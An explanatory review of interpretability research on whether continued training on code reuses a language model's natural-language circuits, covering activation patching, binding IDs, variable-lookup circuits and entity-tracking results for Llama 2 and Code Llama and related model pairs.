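# Whether continued training on code reuses a language model's natural-language circuits or builds separate machinery

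## What code training is, and what reuse would look like inside a model

Many of the language models that write software started as general models, which developers trained to predict text of all kinds, mostly ordinary prose, and then trained further on large amounts of source code. After this second round, the models are better at programming, and some also improve at tasks in plain English. Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024), in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, found that several keep better track of which objects are in which box. It is much less clear what changed inside these models. Code training might apply the parts that already handle prose to programs, improve those parts, or build new ones.

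The most direct test would be to map how a general model carries out one prose task, then map the same task in the code-specialised model made from it. No published study appears to have done this, so the evidence comes from related experiments. Interpreting them takes some knowledge of how a language model works and of what reuse and separate machinery would each look like in a test.

### How a transformer processes text

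Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Much of the research on what happens next follows *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which describes each token as having a running vector called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector, computes something and adds the result back in, so at any depth the residual stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Layers communicate only through the residual stream, where a component in layer 20 can read information that a component in layer 3 wrote.

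Each layer contains two kinds of components. Attention heads move information between tokens: a head working at one token gives weights to that token and the ones before it, reads from their residual streams, and writes a weighted mixture into the stream of the current token. One set of weights in the head determines where it reads from, and another determines what it copies. After the heads comes a feed-forward layer (the literature often calls it an MLP), which processes each token separately. It consists of thousands of neurons, each of which responds to some pattern in the residual stream and adds its own contribution in proportion. If x stands for the residual streams that enter a layer with k heads, the layer computes

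x′ = x + h₁(x) + … + hₖ(x), and then x″ = x′ + m(x′),

where each h is a head and m is the feed-forward layer. At the end, the model converts the residual stream of the last token into a score for every possible next token.

### Continued pretraining

What each head and neuron does depends on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Pretraining starts from random weights. The model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. This produces a base model. Continued pretraining uses the same procedure on a large new body of text, but starts from the already trained weights. Fine-tuning also starts from trained weights, but uses a smaller dataset chosen for a particular purpose.

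Meta's Code Llama is the standard example of continued training on code. In *Code Llama*, Rozière, Gehring and colleagues (2023) took Llama 2, a general model trained on 2 trillion tokens, and trained most sizes of it on 500 billion more, 85% of them code. They kept the same architecture and, apart from four special markers, the same way of splitting text into tokens. Every attention head in Llama 2 therefore has a counterpart at the same position in Code Llama that started with the same weights.

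This shared ancestry makes a part-by-part comparison sensible, because models trained separately can do the same job in different places. *What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) compared two independently trained code models and found the circuits for the same programming concepts around layers 17 to 19 in one and layers 6 to 7 in the other.

### Finding the components behind a behaviour

A circuit is a small set of components and connections that together produce a given behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. Its 26 attention heads let the model correctly complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, others use that signal to steer attention away from "John", and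 a last group copies the remaining name to the output.

Researchers find such circuits by interfering with the model. The simplest method is ablation, which means disabling a component and seeing what stops working. They can set the component's output to zero or replace it with its average over many similar prompts. Averaging removes less information. In the example above, it erases which name a head is carrying but preserves the fact that the head is carrying a name.

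Activation patching is more selective. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". A researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its internal values, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and replaces one component's value with the saved one. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that component carries information about the landmark. The method does not pick out components that deal only with English grammar, because the grammar is the same in both prompts. Copying values from a prompt that produces the behaviour into one that doesn't shows which values are enough to restore it, and copying in the other direction shows which values the behaviour needs.

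Ordinary patching affects everything downstream of the component. Path patching restricts the change to what one component passes to one other, which reveals the connections in a circuit. Wang and colleagues used it to show that the heads that copy "Mary" depend on the heads that steer attention away from "John".

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) measure how much of a model's behaviour a candidate circuit accounts for. They call this faithfulness and calculate it as F(C)/F(M), where F(M) is the full model's accuracy and F(C) is the accuracy that remains when they ablate the heads outside the circuit. Suppose a model reads that the apple is in Box F and the computer is in Box Q, and must say what Box F contains. If the full model gets 80 of 100 such questions right and the circuit alone gets 72, faithfulness is 0.9. Both of these studies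 define the circuit as a list of attention heads and leave the feed-forward layers switched on, so a high score doesn't rule out substantial changes to the neurons in those layers during training.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a fact from the model's internal values, such as whether Box F is empty. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but showing that the model uses it takes an intervention.

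### Three possible outcomes

The question about Box F has a counterpart in code. A program assigns "apple" to the variable f and "computer" to the variable q, then prints f, and the model must predict the output. Suppose that a set of heads in the base model answers the prose question. After continued pretraining on code, the model could handle the program in three main ways. Under reuse, the same heads handle it, essentially unchanged. Under strengthening, the same heads still handle it, but training has made them better at it or added further heads that play the same roles. Under separate machinery, other components handle it, and the prose heads contribute little.

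The outcomes lead to different predictions for three kinds of experiment.

| Experiment | Reuse | Strengthening | Separate machinery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable the prose components in the code-specialised model and give it the code task | Accuracy on code falls about as far as accuracy on prose | Accuracy on code falls sharply, though added components may preserve some of it | Accuracy on code mostly survives, while accuracy on prose collapses |
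| Run both models on the same input and copy the values of the prose components from the code-specialised model into the base model | The base model performs about as before | The base model improves towards the level of the code-specialised model | Copying these components brings no gain; any gain comes from components outside the prose circuit |
| List the components behind each task in each model | The prose lists of the two models match, and the code list matches them | The old prose list reappears, possibly inside a longer one, and the code list overlaps heavily with it | The code list has little in common with the prose list, which may itself be unchanged |

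None of these experiments is decisive alone. Disabling components can mislead because models have backups. When Wang and colleagues disabled the heads that copy the name, backup heads that are not normally involved in the task took over part of the work. If a model remains accurate on code after an ablation, it might therefore be using separate machinery, or only backups for the disabled components.

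The second experiment is cross-model patching, which Prakash and colleagues introduced. It works only if the two models encode information in compatible ways. If patching in values from the other model improves the base model, the result is informative, because those values would hardly help by accident. If patching makes performance worse, the result is harder to interpret, because the same component may be doing the same job in a slightly different internal format. If a model gets better at a prose task after code training, an unchanged prose circuit cannot explain the gain on its own, so something must have improved either in the circuit or around it.

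Comparisons of component lists need the most care. Comparing only the two models' prose lists cannot distinguish reuse from separate machinery, because an old prose circuit could remain unchanged alongside a new one for code. A large overlap between a prose list and a code list may also be very weak evidence of reuse. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits from five models for six tasks, including addition, logic puzzles and science questions. When the components were attention heads and whole feed-forward layers, disabling a task's own circuit hurt performance on that task only 0.7 to 5.4 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit, depending on the extraction method. Circuits made of single neurons were far more specific, with a gap of roughly 27 to 29 points, but few of the same neurons recurred across examples of the same task.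 *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) also attributes most of the overlap between circuits to a shared set of feed-forward layers.

The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of components that two lists share divided by the number that appear on either. Two lists of ten heads with five in common score 5/15, or 0.33. Such a score needs a baseline for comparison. In one of Li and Subramani's comparisons, circuits for different tasks averaged 0.56. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026), which identifies circuits differently, reports only 0.145 for arithmetic in digits against the same arithmetic in English words. A claim that code reuses a prose circuit should therefore include a comparison with a third, unrelated task, to show that the overlap is larger than any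 two tasks would produce. Results can also depend on the choice of prompts. In *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*, Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026) studied ten code models and saw one measurement drop from about 1.6 to about 0.01 when they replaced their own prompts with functions from an existing collection.

Separate machinery is a realistic outcome, at least for other pairs of skills. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) reports that grammar and arithmetic circuits overlap little, and that neither kind does the other's tasks well. The three outcomes can also coexist in one model. For example, heads that fetch a value might work on both prose and code, while neurons that recognise a closing bracket work only on code.

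### What the comparison can and cannot isolate

A base model has usually seen code before it is trained further to specialise in it. Llama 2's training data already included about 80 billion tokens of code, or 4% of the total. Code Llama's further training added some 425 billion, so comparing the two models means comparing a moderate amount of code with roughly six times as much. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) points out that including code has become common practice even for models that are not meant for programming. A "prose circuit" in such a model is a circuit that does a prose task, though code may have helped to shape it from the start.

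The descendant may also differ in ways unrelated to code. Rozière and colleagues changed how Code Llama represents token positions to let it handle longer inputs, and they trained most sizes of the model to fill in gaps in a text as well as continue it. Either change could plausibly affect attention heads that retrieve information from earlier in a passage.

A second difficulty is that many experiments on code and reasoning train models from scratch on mixtures of prose and code, rather than continuing to train a finished model. The two designs can use the same architecture and training objective and differ only in their starting weights, as *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts* (2026) explains for its own comparison. That difference is important for the question of reuse, because a model that learns prose and code together has no earlier prose circuit for code to take over. Finding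 components that serve both in such a model would show that training can reach a shared solution, but not that later training on code reuses what an earlier stage built.

Rozière and colleagues compared both designs for their 7-billion-parameter model. The version that started from random weights needed the whole training run to reach the prediction error that Code Llama reached about halfway through. Something in Llama 2 evidently helped with learning code. It could equally have been circuits for prose, general knowledge, familiarity with English words in comments and variable names, or what it had learned from the 80 billion tokens of code.

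### Why code might reuse prose machinery, and why it might not

The best reason to expect reuse is that stories and programs pose a similar problem, since both introduce named things, change them, and refer back to them later. Dynamic semantics, a branch of linguistics, treats the meaning of a sentence as an instruction to update a state of information, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Semantics* (2010) compares this to running a program. If x holds 12 and z holds 3, the statement z := x produces a new state in which z also holds 12. "Move the map from Box 6 to Box 2" changes the state of a story in much the same way. According to the original edition of that entry, the definition of programming languages such as C was a prime source of inspiration for the linguistic theory. A pronoun also works rather like a variable. In "Mary met a student yesterday. He needed help",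 the reader has to look up whom "he" stands for.

Correct code depends on keeping track of what each variable holds, so Kim and colleagues suggest that code may train this skill harder than prose does. Continued pretraining also starts from weights that already contain some mechanism for looking things up. Adjusting that mechanism is plausibly an easier way to improve predictions than building a second one, though training isn't guaranteed to do so. Programs are also full of ordinary language. *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora* (Casalnuovo, Sagae and Devanbu, 2018) points out that programmers write for each other as well as for machines, and keep inventing names such as registeredStudent, whose parts are English words.

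Much of the case against reuse comes from the same source. English is often ambiguous. In "They saw the building with a telescope", the telescope may belong to the viewers or to the building, and only context can decide. Programming languages have grammars designed to exclude such ambiguity, so a model reading code has less need for machinery that weighs one reading against another. Code also has a small, closed set of reserved words like "for" and "if", and it is more repetitive than English even after controlling for grammar. Some of its most common tokens, such as the combinations of braces, quotation marks and colons that hold data together, are rare in web prose, as *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) observes. A model might well learn dedicated components for material like this. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) describes a transformer that learned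 to look up variables after training only on artificial programs, so that ability does not have to build on prose. There is a loose parallel in humans, who read code mainly with domain-general cortex, as *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) notes.

Exact scope may be the hardest feature of code for prose machinery to absorb. Under the rules in the Python documentation's *Execution model*, a name that receives a value inside a function is local to that function unless the programmer declares otherwise. Consider this program:

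```python
x = 1
def f():
    x = 2
f()
print(x)
```

It prints 1, because the x inside the function is a different variable from the x outside. A model that retrieved the latest value given to x would answer 2, though that shortcut would work for a story in which a box's contents change several times. An experiment in which every name receives a single value cannot distinguish the shortcut from an understanding of scope.

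## How models tie names to values in prose and in programs

Lookup is simplest when each name receives one value and keeps it, because scope and reassignment make it harder. A story might start "The apple is in Box C, the book is in Box F", and a program might start "x = 5; y = 3". If the story continues "Box F contains the", the next word should be "book", and if the program continues "print(y)", the output should be 3. Both tasks require the model to know which item goes with which name, not just which items have come up. It can't have memorised the pairing during training, because the pairing exists only in this text. Researchers use the term variable binding for tying a name to a value in a way that lets the model look up the value later.

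### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models solve this problem with internal tags, which they call binding IDs. Most of their texts were about people and places: one puts Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. Applied to the boxes, the mechanism has four steps:

1. The model sets up one tag for each pair in the text, say tag 0 for the first pair and tag 1 for the second. The tags are the same whatever the words are.
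2. At the token "C", the residual stream carries the name of the box together with tag 0. At "F", it carries that box's name together with tag 1.
3. At "apple", the residual stream carries the item together with tag 0, and at "book" it carries the item together with tag 1.
4. When the text asks about Box F, the model retrieves the item whose tag matches the one on Box F.

In the program, x and 5 would share one tag, and y and 3 would share another. Feng and Steinhardt worked only with English, so this account of the program is a guess.

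"How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?" tests the idea that a model links a name to its value by giving both the same tag. The tests patched single tokens in LLaMA-30B, a general model from the generation before Llama 2, using texts that matched two people with two countries. If the residual stream at an item holds only the item and its tag, replacing one item should leave the rest of the text undisturbed. When the first person's country was replaced with the activations for a country from a different text, the model gave the new country's capital for that person and still answered correctly for the second. Altering the position signal so that the two names appeared to have swapped places hardly changed the answers, so the model wasn't simply pairing each name with whatever stood nearest to it.

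A more demanding test is to change a tag while leaving the item alone. Feng and Steinhardt assumed that the model adds the two together, so that

value at an item = f(item) + b(k),

where f(item) is a vector for the item and b(k) is a vector for tag k. There is no way to read b(k) off directly, but the difference between two tags is easy to estimate. They took the values at the second item in hundreds of texts, subtracted the values at the first item, and averaged. The items themselves cancel out, which leaves b(1) − b(0). Adding this difference to "apple" and subtracting it from "book" should swap their tags, and the model should then answer that Box C contains the book.

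With two pairs in the text, swapping the tags on the items cut accuracy from at least 99% to at most 3%, because the model now gave the other pair's answer. Swapping the tags on the names instead had the same effect. Swapping both sets restored accuracy to at least 97%, since every name matched its original item again. Random vectors of the same length made almost no difference. The swap also affected answers that required a further step of reasoning. In one test, LLaMA-65B had to work out which city a person lived in and then find the colour that someone in that city liked. Its accuracy fell from 73–79% to 24–28% after one swap, and recovered after both.

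Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model they tried from the LLaMA and Pythia families, and swapping these tags worked better as the models grew. In LLaMA-13B, they made new tags by mixing ones they had measured. The new tags worked if they were far enough apart, but when two were very similar, accuracy dropped to about 50%, the same as guessing between two items.

Tags also work outside the sentence format they come from, as they would have to if prose and code shared them. In texts about three people and three countries, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the model's own tags with tags measured on other tasks. Accuracy was 88% with tags from the same task, 87% with tags from sentences that list all the people before all the countries, 80% with tags from sentences about who likes which food, and 71% with tags from descriptions of coloured shapes. It was only 47%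 with tags from short biographies. With no tags or with random vectors, accuracy was about 30%, close to chance for three options. A model could therefore have one general set of tags for many kinds of text, although all the texts in this experiment were English sentences.

Feng and Steinhardt also found an exception to this tagging. They gave Tulu-13B, a fine-tuned model, a film review to classify, preceded by a list of options such as "A: Negative" and "C: Positive". They then copied in internal values from a prompt with the two letters swapped, but only at the end of each option word and the space after it, where the two prompts had the same text. This almost completely reversed the model's choice of letter. If the model had been using tags, those positions would have held the same word and tag in both prompts, and copying them would have changed nothing. The model must have stored the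 letter itself alongside the option. A line like "A: Negative" resembles "x = 5" more closely than a sentence about Alice does, so models may not tag variables the way they tag people and boxes.

### Order and its limits

Order is the obvious thing for a tag to record. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, looked for such a signal in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They gave the model sentences about seven boxes, such as one beginning "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M". They recorded the residual stream vectors at the letter of the box in the final question and searched for the directions along which these vectors differed most. In the middle layers, the vectors' positions along one direction followed the order of the boxes, from first to last. The paper calls this position an ordering ID.

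When Dai and colleagues shifted Box Z's vector one step along this direction, the model answered a question about that box with "stone" instead of "coffee". After two steps it answered "map". The steps are only approximate. In this example the third step gave "map" again, and the fourth skipped the next item, "coat", and gave "string".

Order in this sense is different from token position. Dai and colleagues put filler such as "I will find out that" at the start of the text, which pushes every later token back but leaves the boxes in the same order. The signal followed the order of the boxes and had almost no correlation with the length of the filler. This fits Feng and Steinhardt's finding that the model's answers stay the same when two names' apparent positions are swapped, because the swap did not change the names' tags.

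The ordering signal also depends surprisingly little on meaning. When Dai and colleagues rewrote the sentences so that the items were no longer in the boxes ("I see apple, somewhere else there is Box E"), the signal at each item still matched the signal at the corresponding box nearly as well. The signal therefore seems to be a kind of running count that a model can use for binding, but that doesn't by itself record that two things are related. Such a count could apply just as well to the lines of a program. Dai and colleagues found the same direction in several other models, including Float-7B, which had extra training. Their intervention raised the score of one target item about twice as much in Float-7B as in Llama 2, but they also scaled it up by a factor of 5 instead of 3, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the extra training.

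Order explains the answers well when a text contains two or three pairs, but not when the list is long. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied lists of 20 pairs and designed their prompts to separate three ways of finding an answer. A shortened version of the design uses two texts:

- "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea." The question is what Tim loves.
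- "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea." The question is what Ann loves.

They patched the residual stream at the last token of the first text with its value from the second text. The model's answer then depends on the information that vector encoded.

| Mechanism | What the vector carries | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The place of the pair in the list: second | jam |
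| Lexical | The name in the question: Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to the answer itself: pie | pie |

The last row could also mean that the vector already contained the finished answer, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran a separate experiment to rule this out.

In a small version of Google's Gemma 2, the positional mechanism determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers, and the lexical and reflexive mechanisms had more influence. Many of the other answers were near misses, in which the model chose an item a few places away. A formula that combined all three mechanisms reproduced the model's next-token probabilities with 95% agreement. Gur-Arieh and colleagues saw the same mixture in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, but ran all ten tasks on only two of them.

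The reflexive mechanism exists because information in these models flows only from left to right. In "Ann loves ale", the word "ale" comes after "Ann", so its vector can contain information about the name, and the model can later find "ale" by searching for "Ann". This method fails for the question "Who loves ale?" because "Ann" comes before "ale", so the vector for "Ann" contains no information about ale. The model needs some other way to point back to "Ann".

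"The apple is in Box C" puts the item before the name, while "x = 5" puts the name before the value. On Gur-Arieh and colleagues' account, a model could find 5 by searching for x, but it couldn't find the apple by searching for Box C. An experiment that compared these two formats might find different mechanisms and attribute them to code when word order caused the difference. "Box C contains the apple" would match the assignment better because it also puts the name first.

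### Variables in arithmetic and in toy programs

Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, looked for the components that fetch the value of a variable in LLaMA-13B. Their prompts assign two-digit numbers to x and y and then ask for a sum or a difference. Suppose x is 52, y is 31, and the question is x + y, so that the answer is 83. Components that fetch the value of x should meet two conditions:

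- **Value Dependence.** If a second prompt has x = 25, copying these components' outputs from that prompt into the first should change the answer to 56.
- **Operation Invariance.** If a second prompt asks for x − y, copying the outputs should leave the answer at 83, because the value of x is the same in both.

Davies and colleagues tested the model's 1,640 attention heads and feed-forward layers together rather than one at a time. They gave each component a weight between 0 and 1 that set how much of its output to replace. They trained these weights to satisfy both conditions while replacing as few components as possible, then rounded each weight to 0 or 1. Ten components remained: nine attention heads in layers 11 to 19 and one later feed-forward layer.

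On new problems, patching these ten components gave the expected answer 84% of the time for Value Dependence and 82% for Operation Invariance, compared with 18% and 91% without patching. The same components also worked for multiplication, which was not used in the search. Value Dependence was again 84%, and swapping between addition and multiplication left the answer unchanged in 91% of cases. The model apparently retrieves x in much the same way whichever operation follows.

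The second condition was essential. When Davies and colleagues searched with Value Dependence alone, they reached 93% on that condition but only 11% on Operation Invariance, and the search picked out a group of late feed-forward layers. Those layers probably carry the result of the calculation, which also changes whenever x does. A test of whether code and prose share a lookup mechanism could easily pick out components that only produce the answer, too.

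The experiment by Davies and colleagues was small, with 90 test problems. They checked only the first digit of each answer and patched only at the last token. The components they found bring the value of x to where the model needs it, but the experiment doesn't show how the model first connected x to 52.

That earlier step is easier to follow in a model that has learned nothing else. For *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière trained a small transformer from scratch on 450,000 artificial programs. Each program has 16 assignments and a final line that asks for the value of one variable. Some assignments give a variable a digit, and others point to an earlier variable, so the model may have to follow a chain. A shortened program might look like this:

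```
x = 5
y = 3
z = x
w = z
#w:
```

The answer is 5, which takes three steps to find, and y is a distraction.

The model learned in three phases. For the first 800 training steps it learned only that the answer had to be a digit, and it got about 12% right, close to chance. Accuracy then jumped to 56% and stayed there for thousands of steps while the model relied on shortcuts. It tended to give the number on the first line, or sometimes the second. These shortcuts often worked because long chains tend to start near the top of the program. From about step 34,000 the model developed a general method, and accuracy eventually passed 99.9%, even for chains of four steps.

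Patching showed how the general method works. In the example, the value 5 is copied from the first line to the "x" at the end of "z = x", then to the "z" at the end of "w = z", and finally to the question. Attention heads in layers 6 to 9 do most of this copying, and heads in layer 11 deliver the result. One head in layer 8 takes part in two successive steps, so the model doesn't need a dedicated head for each step of the chain. At the end of each line, the residual stream contains both the variable's name and its number, in separate sets of directions. Replacing only the number directions changed the answer as predicted in 92% of cases, and replacing only the name directions did so in 87%. The researchers compare this to computer memory, in which a name serves as the address of a value. The mechanism also resembles the lexical one in prose, where a model finds "ale" by searching for "Ann".

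The finished model still used the old shortcut when the answer was on the first line, and the general method overrode it only where the shortcut would have failed. Training can evidently build a better mechanism around an existing one without removing it, which makes it more plausible that continued pretraining on code could extend a prose mechanism. But this model was not trained on any prose, so it had no prose mechanism to extend.

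### Stories and Python in the same layers

In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2023) ran the same experiment on prose and code. They built ORION, a collection of 15 tasks that require a model to retrieve something. In some, the model reads a short story and names the city or the main character. Others involve translation, general knowledge or word problems about coloured pencils. In the Python tasks, the model reads a few function definitions and then lines such as `D = Circle(Point(0, 0), 5)`, and has to complete `print(calculate_circumference(`. The function takes a circle, so the right answer is `D`.

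Every ORION prompt has a context, such as a story, and a request, such as a question about it. Suppose one prompt asks for the city in its story, and another asks something else about a story in which Bob is in Paris. When Variengien and Winsor patched the residual stream at the last token of the second prompt, in a middle layer, with its value from the first, the model answered "Paris", combining the first prompt's request with the second prompt's story. Patching in an early layer had no effect, and patching in a late layer made the model give the first prompt's answer. The middle layers therefore appear to identify the request, and the later layers find the answer in the context.

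They repeated this with 18 models, from GPT-2 small to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. The models were accurate enough to study in 106 combinations of model and task. In 98 of these, the patched model still gave the expected answer at least 70% of its normal probability. In large models, the split seemed to be missing from a simple task of repeating an earlier pattern, perhaps because these models do both parts of such an easy task at once. In the largest Llama 2 model, patching worked best between layers 39 and 43 on every task, so the lookup stage begins at about the same depth for a question about a story as for a half-finished line of Python.

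However, Variengien and Winsor always took both prompts from the same task. They patched stories into stories and Python into Python, but never Python into a story, so it remains unknown whether a request from a program would work in a story. The closest they came to testing across formats was with story questions, which they placed sometimes before the story and sometimes after it. Patching worked between these layouts, so the saved vector seems to represent what the question means and not just how the prompt is laid out.

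### Varied names and the emergence of tags

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) investigate why models develop binding tags. They trained small networks from scratch on sequences like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the right continuation is "tall". The actual sequences used arbitrary tokens in constantly changing pairs, so a network couldn't succeed by memorising the pairs. Li and Webb then measured the flip rate, the share of cases in which swapping the tags makes the network give the other pair's answer. A high flip rate indicates that the network depends on tags.

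Two changes to the training data affected the flip rate. One was to the number of tokens with a fixed role, meaning they appeared only as names or only as attributes. The flip rate was 100% when any token could play either role and fell to 44% when every token had a fixed role. The other change was to the size of the vocabulary. The flip rate was 23% with only five different tokens and close to 100% with all the larger vocabularies.

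A standard transformer and a plain feed-forward network without attention heads both reached 100%. Li and Webb conclude that such mechanisms emerge mainly because of diverse data, not architecture. Less diverse data may only delay these mechanisms. On a separate pattern-completion task, networks with small vocabularies first found a solution based on simple statistics, then developed a more abstract one when training continued long after they had mastered the task.

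One could infer from this that code is good training for binding, although Li and Webb used no code. Programmers can call a variable almost anything, and the same name can appear on either side of an assignment, as x does in "x = 5; z = x", whereas boxes and apples have more predictable roles. But real programs keep reusing a few names, such as i and count, and prose also contains a vast range of names. Feng and Steinhardt found binding tags in general models that had no specialised code training, so continued pretraining on code would start from a model that already has them. That training might make the tags more reliable or more widely used, but Li and Webb's networks all started from random weights, so they provide little guidance on how much it would help.

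### Same algorithm or same components

Two tasks share an algorithm if a model solves them with the same steps, and they share components if the same heads and neurons carry out those steps. A model could use the same algorithm to look up a box's contents in prose and a variable's value in code, but carry it out with different heads and neurons.

The evidence that models use the same broad algorithm for prose and programs is fairly good. Variengien and Winsor found that models first process the request and then search the text, whether the text is a story or Python. The details are less similar. Models reading prose find values using a mixture of order, names and pointers, while the transformer trained only on programs found them mainly by name, with a shortcut for the first line. But these models were very different, and some of the contrast may be due more to their size and training than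 to code.

None of this establishes that code and prose share components. Davies and colleagues showed that the same ten components are used for addition, subtraction and multiplication, but didn't test them on sentences about boxes. Feng and Steinhardt moved tags between tasks, but only between English ones. Both teams worked with LLaMA-13B, so the missing experiments would be practical. Researchers could disable the nine heads that fetch x and check whether the model still answers correctly when asked what is in Box F. They could also measure the difference between two tags on "x = 5; y = 3" and try using it to swap the apple and the book.

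If the second experiment worked, it would show that the model uses compatible tags for code and prose, though not which heads read them. If it failed, the reason might be separate machinery or the difference in word order. Running both experiments on a base model and its code-specialised descendant would come close to the direct comparison that is still missing. The circuit of four groups of heads that Prakash and colleagues mapped for a task about boxes would be a natural starting point for the prose experiments.

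Even then, a low overlap between the components used for a story and for a program would not be enough to show that code has machinery of its own, because the overlap can also be low between similar stories. Variengien and Winsor listed the components of Pythia-2.8B that contributed most directly to each answer about a story. The lists for different prompts overlapped by only 18% on average, compared with 83% for repeated measurements on the same prompt. Some attention heads helped to retrieve the city only if it was a particular one, such as Cusco or Valencia.

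## Entity tracking in prose before and after training on code

In most of the experiments on binding, each name kept the value it started with. Entity tracking also requires a reader to know where things are after people have moved, added or removed them. Researchers have measured this skill in several models before and after training on code, so it is a good way to test whether that training affects how models handle prose.

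### The boxes task

The usual test is the boxes task, which Kim and Schuster introduced in *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (2023). A text describes the contents of seven boxes and then lists up to 12 operations. Each operation puts something into a box, removes something from a box, or moves something from one box to another. The model then has to complete a sentence such as "Box 0 contains". Here is a shortened example with four boxes:

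> Box 0 contains the apple, Box 1 contains the book and the key, Box 2 contains the map, Box 3 contains the bell. Move the book from Box 1 to Box 0. Remove the apple from Box 0. Put the coin into Box 2.

After two operations, Box 0 contains the book. After one operation each, Box 1 contains the key and Box 2 contains the map and the coin. No operation affected Box 3, so a model can give its contents correctly by copying the opening description. An answer counts as correct only if it lists everything in the box and nothing else.

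Kim and Schuster report accuracy separately for each number of operations on the queried box, because an overall average would hide the difference between copying and tracking. Each operation affects at most two of the seven boxes, so many boxes stay as they were. An overall average was misleading in an earlier study that used beakers of coloured liquid, where a probe recovered about 75% of the beakers' states. Kim and Schuster reanalysed the results and found that the beaker was either unchanged or empty in 88% of the test cases, and that the probe was right in only 3% of the rest.

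### The gap between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5

Kim and Schuster first gave the boxes task to OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and Google's Flan-T5. GPT-3 and Flan-T5 mostly repeated the opening description. GPT-3.5 still gave the right contents for more than a quarter of the changed boxes after seven operations. Its accuracy dropped only slightly when the worked examples in the prompt used different objects and wording from the test, so it was not just filling in a template.

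Unlike GPT-3, GPT-3.5 had trained on a lot of code and received further training based on human feedback. To separate the effects of these two differences, Kim and Schuster compared six OpenAI models. The three GPT-3 models had trained mainly on text, and two of them had also learned from human demonstrations. The three GPT-3.5 models had all trained on code, and one of them had no training on human feedback. All three tracked entities better than the GPT-3 models, which suggested that training on code was the cause. But OpenAI had published little about how it trained these models, so they may have differed in other ways too. Kim and Schuster also warned that the higher scores could reflect some other skill, such as a better grasp of how the parts of a sentence combine.

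The second experiment showed that a model can learn the task without much training on code. T5, a small model pretrained mostly on text, was fine-tuned on examples of the boxes task and became almost perfect on new examples of the same kind. A copy of T5 with random initial weights, trained on the same examples, nearly always answered that the box was empty. Pretraining on text had evidently given T5 something that helped it learn to track changes, even though Flan-T5, its instruction-tuned relative, had shown no sign of tracking them.

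### The same models before and after code training

Kim and colleagues next tested models with better-documented training. They compared general models with the code-specialised models built from them: Llama 2 with Code Llama at three sizes, DeepSeek with DeepSeek-Coder, and Gemma with CodeGemma. The prompt contained two worked examples, one with no operations and one with six. The model had to state the contents of all seven boxes in a new text.

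Smaller models often left out boxes or strayed from the required wording. Kim and colleagues therefore used constrained decoding, which blocks any next token that doesn't fit a fixed pattern, in this case "Box 0 contains …, Box 1 contains …" and so on. This alone raised the overall accuracy of the largest Llama 2 model from 55% to 62%, so some of its errors had come from formatting. As a baseline, they chose up to three objects at random from those mentioned in the same clause as the box. This is harder to beat than a random choice from all the objects in the text.

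The table shows accuracy before and after code training. The last column combines the published results for one to seven operations, weighted by the number of test cases.

| Pair | Further training | No operations | One or more operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B → Code Llama 7B | 500 billion tokens | 66% → 91% | 6% → 11% |
| Llama 2 13B → Code Llama 13B | 500 billion tokens | 77% → 96% | 18% → 40% |
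| Llama 2 70B → Code Llama 70B | 1 trillion tokens | 99% → 99% | 49% → 59% |
| DeepSeek 7B → DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 2 trillion tokens | 72% → 97% | 6% → 38% |
| Gemma 7B → CodeGemma 7B | 500 billion tokens | 96% → 91% | 24% → 30% |
| Random baseline | none | 41% | 14% |

The gains are clear for DeepSeek and the two larger Llama 2 models, but small for CodeGemma and for Code Llama 7B, which stayed below the random baseline on changed boxes even after code training. A model can score this low by repeating the opening description. In an extreme case, the original 7-billion-parameter Llama got 98% of the untouched boxes right but less than 1% of those with a single operation.

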